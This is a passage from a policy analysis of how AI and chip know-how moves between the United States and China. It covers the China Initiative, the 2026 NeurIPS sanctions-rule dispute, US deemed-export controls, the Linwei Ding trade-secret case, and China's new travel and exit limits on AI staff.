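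Chinese companies may also distrust advice from a competitor. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Chinese companies might be more willing to listen to a returnee who had used a technique at an American company, but that person would also know a good deal about how the American company builds its models.

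Some techniques should satisfy both Sheehan and RAND. Filtering hacking material out of training data made Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous, and there is no obvious way for this method to make a model more capable. Tests of whether a model can attack a network are a harder case, because a developer can use the same exercises to train the model to carry out attacks.

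## The China Initiative and the NeurIPS sanctions rule

Researchers need to stay in touch with foreign colleagues to explain safety techniques to them. Two American measures have put that contact at risk. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative prosecuted scientists over their ties to China, and in March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS briefly barred papers from many Chinese companies. Because neither measure targeted weak or unimportant research, the disruption gives some idea of how valuable the contact was.

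### How the prosecutions ended

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. He also told prosecutors to look for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in universities and laboratories whom Beijing might use to obtain technology.

The Justice Department never defined which cases belonged to the Initiative, so counts differ. MIT Technology Review built a database in 2021 and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, almost 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Twenty-three involved what prosecutors called research integrity, which usually meant a scientist had not told an American funder about a job or grant in China.

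Several of the best-known academic cases collapsed.

| Scientist | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hid a post at a Beijing university from NASA | Acquitted in September 2021 |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hid Chinese ties from the Department of Energy | Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas | Hid a post at a university in Fuzhou | A jury convicted him on four counts, and judges overturned all four by July 2024 |
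| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lied about a Chinese talent programme and his income from it | Convicted in December 2021 and given six months' house arrest |
| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State | Hid Chinese posts and funding while using about $4.1 million in American grants | Pleaded guilty and received 37 months in prison |

None of the five worked mainly on AI, so the Initiative probably affected AI researchers mostly by frightening them. Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's head of national security, ended it in February 2022. He said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under one label had created a harmful perception of bias.

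### What the investigators found

Despite the collapsed cases, some scientists had failed to disclose foreign ties. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, began asking universities about their scientists' ties abroad. By mid-2020 it had investigated 189 people, nearly all over ties to China. About 70 percent had failed to disclose a foreign grant, and just over half had not disclosed a place in a foreign talent programme.

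A funder that doesn't know about a scientist's second job cannot tell whether it is paying twice for the same work, or whether the scientist has a reason to pass on any confidential proposals they review. In about 5 percent of the cases, the scientist had broken the NIH's rules on peer review. The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that the total had reached 246 people, of whom 103 had lost their jobs.

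Outright theft was rarer among academics, but it occurred. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who ran laboratories at a children's hospital in Ohio, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets about exosomes, tiny particles that cells release. They had set up a company in China to sell the technology. The Initiative also covered more conventional spying, including a Chinese intelligence officer's attempt to obtain jet-engine designs.

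Defenders of the China Initiative say it prevented much more than it punished. John Demers, who ran it until 2021, said over 1,000 researchers with hidden ties to the Chinese military had left the United States after a few arrests in the summer of 2020. That may well have kept some technology in the country. But nobody can say what those people would have taken, and in July 2021 prosecutors dropped the charges against five of the researchers they had arrested.

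Critics of the policy also accept part of this case. The Quincy Institute favours a less confrontational foreign policy, but its paper *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* calls theft and undisclosed conflicts of interest real concerns and supports tighter controls on research with military uses. It objects to treating all exchange as equally risky, since universities publish most of their fundamental research anyway. This argument is strong for a machine-learning paper that will be online within weeks, but weaker for unpublished methods and for anyone with access to a company's code.

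### What happened to the scientists' work

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues used publication records from 2010 to 2021 to study how the NIH investigations affected life scientists in the United States. They compared scientists who had earlier worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to the others. The drop was clearer in the impact of their papers than in the number of papers, and it was larger in fields that had received more NIH money.

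The pandemic makes the later years harder to interpret, because China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries. But closed borders alone don't obviously explain why the harm was greater in the fields with the most NIH funding. The scientists themselves said in interviews that the investigations had made them reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, according to AlShebli, Memon and colleagues in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*.

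Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared researchers in China who had written papers with Americans to those who had written papers with Europeans. After 2018, the first group worked less with Americans, and the average quality of their papers and the standing of their co-authors fell relative to the second group. These declines were largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated.

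This is good evidence that American co-authors had been contributing something hard to replace. It is less clear that the prosecutions alone caused the loss, because the United States also tightened visas for Chinese students that year, which would have affected people with American partners more than people with European ones. The estimate therefore includes the effects of the general worsening of relations.

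The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them.

An association that campaigns for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and people who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer. The Initiative was also still in force for most of that period. The percentages may therefore overstate how common the fear was, and considering leaving does not mean a scientist will leave. Of the 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The answers about grants are more worrying in practice, because a scientist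 can stay and still give up research that grants would have funded.

### Are joint AI papers better because they are joint?

AlShebli and colleagues have the most direct evidence about AI. They analysed about 5.4 million papers and 363,000 scientists from 2000 to 2021, and assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually runs the laboratory. They tested whether papers led from the US or China did better with a co-author in the other country.

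Joint teams are larger and more often based at leading institutions than teams with nobody in China, so the study matched papers on year, team size and the last author's institution. For example, it would compare a 2015 paper with five authors, the last at Stanford and another in China, with five-author papers from that year whose last author was at Stanford and that had no author in China. The study measured impact by citations in the first two years.

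Papers led from China received more citations throughout the period if they had an American co-author. For papers led from the United States, having a Chinese co-author made no difference to citations in the first decade, but papers with one received significantly more in the last five years. The advantage was greater in AI than in any of seven other fields of computer science.

Matching cannot show why the authors decided to work together. Someone with an unusually promising idea may find it easier to recruit a partner abroad, and the idea would then explain both the partnership and the citations. AlShebli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing papers with the same last author. The advantage persisted, so better leaders alone cannot explain it. But a leader may invite foreign colleagues to join their stronger projects.

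A joint paper also has a home audience in each country. AlShebli and colleagues tried to account for this by excluding citations from the country that led the paper, and the pattern remained. But for American-led papers, this still counts citations from China, where the Chinese co-author's colleagues are. Xie and Freeman found that papers written entirely in China cite American work by diaspora authors unusually often. China's AI research community also grew rapidly during the same five years in which Chinese co-authors became associated with more citations for American papers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from more people hearing about the work, which is useful but does not make the research better.

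Conference results are some evidence that joint papers are better research. A larger share of them appeared at five leading AI conferences, where reviewers are not supposed to know who the authors are. But this comparison did not adjust for team size or institution, and reviewers can often tell who wrote a paper that is already online.

Together with Aghion's results, the evidence suggests that collaboration causes some of the advantage, though probably less than the citation figures imply. Neither study covers the period since ChatGPT's release, when much of the most valuable work moved into companies that publish less.

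AlShebli and colleagues also found that scientists who had moved between the two countries accounted for much of the contact. AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China had an American co-author on 54 percent of their later papers, compared with 3 percent for similar scientists in China who had not made that move. For those who had moved the other way, the figures were 42 percent and 1.5 percent. Judging by their names, at least 96 percent of the movers in each direction had Asian ancestry. A policy that makes Chinese-born scientists nervous about their contacts therefore affects the people who do most to connect the two countries.

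These links last for years. Among people who had moved to China, the share of papers with an American co-author fell from 57 percent just after the move to about 36 percent a decade later. Among those who had moved to the United States, the share with a Chinese co-author rose from 45 to 51 percent. The ten-year figures cover only people who moved by 2011, so later migrants may behave differently.

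### Four days in March 2026

By the time the NeurIPS sanctions rule appeared, China was contributing as much to the conference as the United States. The Wire China, a news magazine, cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented in 2025. Tsinghua University was the most common author affiliation, followed by Google, according to KrASIA.

The NeurIPS organisers published their 2026 handbook on 23 March. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the handbook explained that American law barred the California-based NeurIPS Foundation from providing "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool.

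The trouble came from the handbook's link to a search tool that covered all of the Treasury's sanctions lists. The strictest list covers "Specially Designated Nationals", with whom Americans may do almost no business. Other lists impose narrower limits. Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii, for example, are on one that stops Americans from buying their shares, a restriction unrelated to reviewing their papers. Because the tool included every list, the handbook appeared to ban dozens of Chinese organisations. The Wire China reported that the ban also seemed to extend to their collaborators, so a university professor with a co-author at Huawei could have been affected.

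The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on 25 March by urging Chinese researchers not to submit papers or review them. Two senior researchers at Tencent turned down roles at the conference. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to any listed institution, also protested, refusing to review papers because the policy "unfairly harms researchers", according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

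On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific societies, joined the boycott. It accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The organisers withdrew the rule later that day, Baptista reported. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and apologised for the alarm.

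The corrected rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars only Specially Designated Nationals and those who represent or are affiliated with them. It still attributes the list to the State Department, although the Treasury maintains it. Baptista notes that earlier conferences had applied the same restriction, so neither the law nor the practice had changed.

The speed of the reversal suggests that the organisers needed to keep their Chinese authors and reviewers. NeurIPS received 21,575 papers in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and each needs several reviewers. But if the lawyers' mistake was genuine, the organisers might have corrected it within days even without a boycott.

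### After the reversal

CAST did not change its position. According to CAST's *Statement* (2026), it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026, or count papers accepted there as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects. It left some room for compromise by continuing to recognise the influence of papers that Chinese societies had themselves evaluated. CAST's policy also covered only its own funding, so a university could still reward a professor for a NeurIPS paper.

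Some researchers nonetheless expected a penalty. One who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared officials would consider it "politically incorrect". He added that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

NeurIPS still grew. It drew about 35,000 people to Sydney, Atlanta and Paris in December and accepted 7,896 main-track papers, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*. The year before, it drew about 25,000 people and accepted 5,290 papers.

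Those totals do not show how many of the authors were Chinese, but they make a mass boycott unlikely. Of the sampled authors, 41 percent worked in China. If the same share of the 2025 papers came from there, and the number of Chinese papers had then halved, other countries would have needed about 6,800 accepted papers to reach the 2026 total, more than twice as many as they had the year before. The growth could easily hide smaller losses.

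Chinese scientists also kept prominent roles. The organisers invited Liu Tie-Yan, the founding president of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, to give the first main talk in Sydney. He is the first person working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to be invited to give a main talk, according to a count in 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). His invitation is a sign of China's independence, but he had spent more than 20 years at an American company, Microsoft, where he was a deputy head of its Beijing laboratory.

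Evidence from another conference suggests that visas may keep more people away than official disapproval does. The China Computer Federation downgraded IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, before its 2026 meeting in Bremen. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 percent of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Although 669 Chinese participants registered, far fewer seemed to be in Bremen. An Bo, a senior organiser, said that German officials in Guangzhou had refused many of their visas.

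### Who lost what

China lost some good co-authors, but probably not much AI capability. DeepSeek and Moonshot started building their models a year after the Initiative ended, relying mostly on published methods and staff already in China. The Initiative may also have given China some talent by encouraging experienced scientists to return. Even Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

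AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States has more to lose from separation. American AI papers had the greatest impact when written with Chinese partners, while Chinese papers had more impact with partners in five other countries, including Britain and India, than with Americans. This ranking is only exploratory. Chinese researchers may work with Indian colleagues only on exceptional projects, for instance, which would raise the average impact of their joint papers.

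American universities may be losing students as well. A computer science professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. He blamed the climate of suspicion, although visa rules and better jobs in China would have the same effect. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney found that US-China AI collaboration peaked in 2019, a year after the Initiative began. The pandemic followed almost immediately, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the Initiative caused the decline.

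The effect on safety norms is the hardest to estimate, because nobody seems to have measured it. The Quincy Institute argues that exchange made Chinese science more open and more willing to submit to international review, and notes that China modelled its main science foundation on the American one. That is plausible, but openness and safety can conflict in AI, because a researcher who has learned to publish everything may also publish the weights of a dangerous model.

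NeurIPS promotes some safety norms directly. In recent years it has required authors to complete a checklist with questions about harmful uses of their work and safeguards for releasing risky models. Researchers in Beijing answer the same questions as researchers in Boston, even if they have never lived abroad. Many may treat the checklist as a formality. But if Chinese authors had left for domestic conferences, they would have followed whatever rules those conferences set.

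Senior Chinese and American scientists have kept meeting to discuss the risks of AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023, more than a year after the Initiative ended. Contact between less famous researchers is more fragile. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. During such a visit, a Chinese student might hear how an American laboratory decides that a model is too dangerous to release, including arguments that are never published.

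## American export controls on what people know

If an American researcher explains an unpublished method to a Chinese student, American law can treat the explanation as an export, whether the student is in Beijing or California. The controls are strict for a few chip-making processes, but as of December 2026 they cover little of the know-how needed to train an AI model.

### When a conversation is an export

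American export rules cover goods and also "technology", which means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the basic definitions. A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. An employer can release technology by explaining it in speech or writing, or by letting someone inspect equipment or documents, but an inspection counts only if it reveals the technology.

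The rule does not apply to immigrants who have become American citizens or hold a green card, or to refugees and people with asylum, whom Bureau of Industry and Security guidelines call "protected individuals". For everyone else, the release counts as an export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under the separate, stricter rules for weapons, every citizenship a person has ever held matters.

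Citizenship is a crude guide to who will pass technology on. The rule covers a Chinese citizen who has lost touch with everyone in China, but not a naturalised American who talks to former classmates in Shanghai every week.

American export controls exempt published information, including anything the public can get without restriction from a library, a website or an open conference, and manuscripts that researchers send to a journal or a foreign co-author in the hope of publishing them. A laboratory can therefore free a method from export control by posting it online. The regulations also exempt the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no limits on doing so. If a company decides to keep a result secret, the regulations apply to that result again.

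Even a secret method does not always need a licence. The Bureau keeps a list of sensitive items and the countries for which each item needs a licence. A company can usually share unlisted technology with anyone who is not on a government blacklist, unless the company knows it will help with something like nuclear weapons or military intelligence.

### A Chinese engineer in California

Suppose a company in California hired an engineer from Shanghai in 2025. She has a work visa but no green card, and she is not on any blacklist. Her colleagues want to show her four things.

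| What they show her | Licence needed in December 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The factory process for gate-all-around transistors | Yes | It is on the control list, and she is a Chinese citizen hired after the cut-off date |
| A published method for training a language model | No | Published information is exempt |
| The company's own unpublished training method | Normally no | The regulations cover it, but it is not on the control list |
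| A model's weights | Normally no | Downloadable weights are published, and private ones are no longer on the list |

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side, allowing smaller and more efficient chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* requires a company to get a licence before releasing the manufacturing process to a Chinese citizen, and officials presume they will refuse. If the company already employed that person on 6 September 2024, a general licence covers the release, as a flowchart by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024) shows, and the company only has to report it.

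The control is also narrow. According to *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the list entry, the control covers the process used in a chip factory but not a chip's layout file. The rules exempt deemed exports of technology for some of the most advanced etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, explains that the exclusions were meant to avoid disrupting research already under way.

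With a green card, the engineer could see all four things without a licence. If she went home and described the gate-all-around process to colleagues in Shanghai without a licence, she would break the law, because American technology stays under the regulations wherever it goes. This is harder to police than the export of goods, because officials can inspect a shipment at a port but will rarely learn of a conversation in another country.

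She could describe the unpublished training method in Shanghai without an export licence, provided no blacklisted company or forbidden use was involved. Her former employer might still have a case against her for revealing a trade secret.

### Americans who work for Chinese chipmakers

A deemed export depends on the nationality of the person who learns something. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also restricted what "US persons" could do for chip factories in China. The term includes American citizens and green-card holders anywhere, as well as anyone physically in the United States. They need a licence for this work even when the machine or technology comes from another country and would otherwise be outside American control.

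The current federal rule, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR), applies to people who approve or deliver supplies for factories making advanced chips, and to those who maintain or repair the equipment there. Clerical work and passing on published information are exempt. The Bureau presumes that it will refuse a licence for a Chinese-owned factory.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, immediately told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA also quickly withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of memory chips. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who all had to work out whether their jobs were still legal.

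Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, spent two decades in Silicon Valley and became an American citizen, but AMEC's 2024 annual report listed him as a Chinese citizen. The rule may not have been why he changed citizenship, but it gave someone in his position a strong reason to.

The Bureau exempted many other people in October 2023. American citizens can now do this work if their employer is headquartered in the United States or an allied country and is not majority-owned by a Chinese company. The exemption therefore covers an American at ASML but not one at a Chinese toolmaker. ASML's machines may still need export licences.

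It is hard to tell how much the loss of these people slowed China's chipmakers, because the same rules also cut off their supply of machines. In December 2022 Washington also put YMTC on a trade blacklist, so any delay there could be due to a lack of engineers, equipment or both.

The rule would not generally stop an American from training language models for a company in Beijing. The older part of the regulation forbids Americans to take any job they know may assist Chinese military intelligence, which could include AI work, but the regulation has no equivalent ban on working on an ordinary chatbot.

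### The rule on model weights

For a time, the control list included some model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is enough to keep 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for most of a year. Exporters would have needed a licence for any country, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that officials would have presumed against granting one. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the rule excluded open-weight models and smaller closed ones.

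In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But the rule stayed in the regulations, and its provision on weights was still there in August 2026. Companies had to decide for themselves how to treat a legal requirement that the government had said it would not enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the control-list entry for weights has been removed.

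The new rule controls computing power instead. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. A Chinese researcher can still learn in California how to train a model, but may have more trouble renting the chips to do it after returning to China.

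Congress has considered going further. In 2024 a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Bureau of Industry and Security require licences to export AI systems and for Americans' work on them abroad, but it did not become law. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban AI exports to China and joint AI research with Chinese organisations. Congress has not passed that bill either.

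Any new control on weights would face two difficulties. First, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to work at other points. Second, courts might treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026) considers that question unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

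### What Liang Mong-song took with him

The career of Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese chip engineer, suggests how much know-how one person can carry between companies. Liang earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 1992. He became one of its leading research managers, left in 2009 and formally joined its South Korean rival Samsung in 2011.

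Samsung began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, some months before TSMC's equivalent was ready, and won part of Apple's order for iPhone processors. TSMC had sued Liang for passing on its secrets. In August 2015, after Samsung's production had begun, Taiwan's highest court upheld a ruling that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

Samsung already had thousands of engineers, some of the best equipment in the world and a research alliance with IBM. Liang could tell its engineers which approaches were likely to work and which to avoid, and they could act on his advice at once. Samsung might have reached the same point without him, but probably later.

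In 2017 Liang moved to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was still struggling with 28-nanometre chips. By the end of 2019 it was mass-producing 14-nanometre ones. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, Liang wrote that he had led more than 2,000 engineers through several generations of technology in three years, and that SMIC had finished developing a 7-nanometre process. He added that work on the next two generations was waiting for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which prints much finer patterns than older equipment. Liang was in a dispute with SMIC's board and had reason to stress his achievements, but independent analysts found 7-nanometre chips from SMIC on the market in 2022.

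SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not allow the export. SMIC instead made its 7-nanometre chips by using older machines to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. In late 2025, as TSMC was starting to make 2-nanometre chips, the research firm TechInsights judged that SMIC's best process still fell short of the 5-nanometre process TSMC had introduced in 2020.

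Liang's know-how helped SMIC get much more out of its existing machines, but it could not make up for the one type of machine that export controls kept out of SMIC's hands. The American rules on people would have done little to stop him. He was in Taiwan when he learned most of what SMIC wanted from him, and the US-persons rule appears not to cover him because he is a Taiwanese citizen working in China. The controls on that one type of machine probably held SMIC back more than any restriction on engineers.

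AI developers also need a team and expensive equipment, but they can rent computing power or use older chips more easily than a chipmaker can work without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. An experienced AI researcher may therefore be able to use more of what they know after moving than a chip engineer can.

### Linwei Ding and stolen trade secrets

Companies can use trade secret law to protect know-how that is not on the control list. Stealing a trade secret is a crime under American law, whatever the thief's nationality and wherever the secret goes. An American who copied Google's files for a start-up in Texas could go to prison.

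Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, was a software engineer at Google. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the evidence at his trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

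During this period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, and police arrested him the following March.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Espionage is the more serious charge and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's government and had written about helping China build computing power to match the best in the world.

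On 20 August a federal judge threw out part of Ding's conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the theft charges but acquitted Ding of espionage. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had deliberately worked with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing against the rest of the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

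In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions law requires a significant theft of trade secrets but not a link to a foreign government, so the acquittal did not prevent the sanctions.

Ding's case is much stronger evidence of theft than most of the China Initiative's cases against academics, because he copied confidential files and was convicted at trial of stealing them. Prosecutors also showed what he promised investors, but the case is weaker evidence that Google's know-how reached China in a usable form, because no public evidence suggests that Zhisuan ever built a supercomputer like Google's. Building one would have required thousands of chips and a team able to adapt the designs.

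The law also works best against people who copy files, because copying leaves a record. It can cover a secret that someone has memorised, but it leaves employees free to use their general skill and experience in a new job, such as the ability to quickly spot a failing training run. California also doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, so a researcher who takes only experience can usually work wherever they like.

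### Whether controls keep know-how in the country

The best argument for controls on people is that tacit knowledge spreads through close contact, so a government can slow a rival by preventing that contact. Chip factories fit this argument well because they depend on visits from the toolmakers' engineers, few people have the necessary experience, and governments can also withhold the machines.

The opposing argument is that people with this knowledge may leave and take it with them. The classic example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 the American government withdrew his security clearance on suspicion of communism and then kept him in the country for five years. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development. Few engineers are as important as Qian, and he might have gone home anyway, but the government's treatment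 of him removed any reason he had to stay.

Modern deemed-export rules are much milder because they don't expel anyone, but they make a Chinese citizen less useful to an employer that works with controlled technology. The Bureau seems to have taken this risk seriously in 2024, when it let existing employees continue working with gate-all-around technology. A Chinese engineer who joined a chipmaker that August could keep access under the general licence, while one who joined in October needed an individual licence.

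Researchers could use that cut-off as a natural experiment, comparing the two groups' later careers to see whether the engineers who lost access were more likely to leave the country. They would have to allow for companies that rushed to hire before the deadline, though there was little time for that because the rule took effect the day it was published. Nobody seems to have done such a study.

The case for extending deemed-export licences to AI training methods looks weak. A licence requirement would have affected everyone in Sheehan and Zhuang's group of Chinese-origin researchers who lacked a green card or American citizenship, even though most of the group stayed in the United States. It also would not have applied to the DeepSeek researchers who learned their skills in China.

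The strongest counterargument is that a single departure could matter a great deal if the person knew a frontier company's most valuable unpublished method. But the company can itself restrict that method to employees who need it for their work. This would also help protect the method from an American employee who leaves for a rival, which a deemed-export rule would not. A company may take too little care because it would suffer only part of the harm if a dangerous capability spread, but the government could respond by setting security standards for everyone with access. China has instead restricted foreign travel for some of its AI staff.

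## China's limits on AI staff leaving the country

In the early 2000s, Chinese provinces offered tax breaks and housing to persuade distinguished emigrants to come home. By 2026, China's AI companies had know-how that foreign rivals wanted, and the government was trying to keep it in the country. The government blocked the sale of a start-up to Meta, began vetting the foreign travel of some AI staff, and gave officials a new power to stop people at the border.

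### The Manus decision

Manus, a Singapore-based company with Chinese founders, makes an AI agent that can code an app or prepare a quarterly budget with little supervision. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce began a review under rules on technology exports, foreign investment and national security, according to Business Today (2026). In March, the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), published by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC.

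On 27 April China's top planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-line statement that did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. The agency applied a foreign investment review system dating from 2021, even though Manus had a Singapore address. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported use of that system to prohibit a foreign takeover in China's AI sector.

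Buying a company is a quick way to acquire tacit knowledge, because the buyer gets a whole team that already works well together. CGTN (2026) reported that Meta had said the two teams were "deeply integrated". The parties can return the shares and the money, but Meta's engineers will remember whatever they learned from their new colleagues. Chinese officials may have kept the chief executive in China to limit that learning, or to put pressure on the company during the review.

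### Travel approval at private companies

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported on 26 May 2026 that some people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Government agencies had chosen people they considered strategically important. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that the controls had begun at DeepSeek earlier in the year and that companies were asking senior researchers to hand in their passports.

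Senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information have long faced limits on leaving the country. In 2023 Reuters reported tighter limits for civil servants and staff of state-linked companies, according to *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Extending the limits to private companies was new. Much of China's best AI talent has developed in those companies since ChatGPT appeared, so controls on state employees alone would not have covered it.

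In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission even for short trips, as summarised in 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). This was not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone on the list. Officials planned to add more people over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Engineers are more likely to return from a conference if their families stay behind, which may be the purpose of the rule.

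These accounts come largely from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. The government does not appear to have published an order or a count of the people affected, so there is better evidence that the limits exist than of how widely they apply.

### What the September rules allow

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a 19-article regulation on exit and entry on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The table summarises Article 4, which covers Chinese citizens, using the Chinese text and translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

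| What the person has done | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Received administrative detention for crossing the border illegally or getting travel documents by fraud | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or a provincial government after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
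| Broken rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce or another State Council department | No term stated |

The second ground applies only to people who have returned from abroad. An engineer who has never left China can fall under the technology clause, for instance by emailing controlled designs to a foreign company. That clause sets no maximum length for the ban.

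The technology clause requires a violation, though the harm need only be possible. Song and Guan, who analysed the regulation for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not use it against someone solely because of their job or employer, and that it creates no general system of exit approvals. If they are right, the regulation cannot be the legal basis for the travel limits Bloomberg described, which depend on a person's importance rather than any offence.

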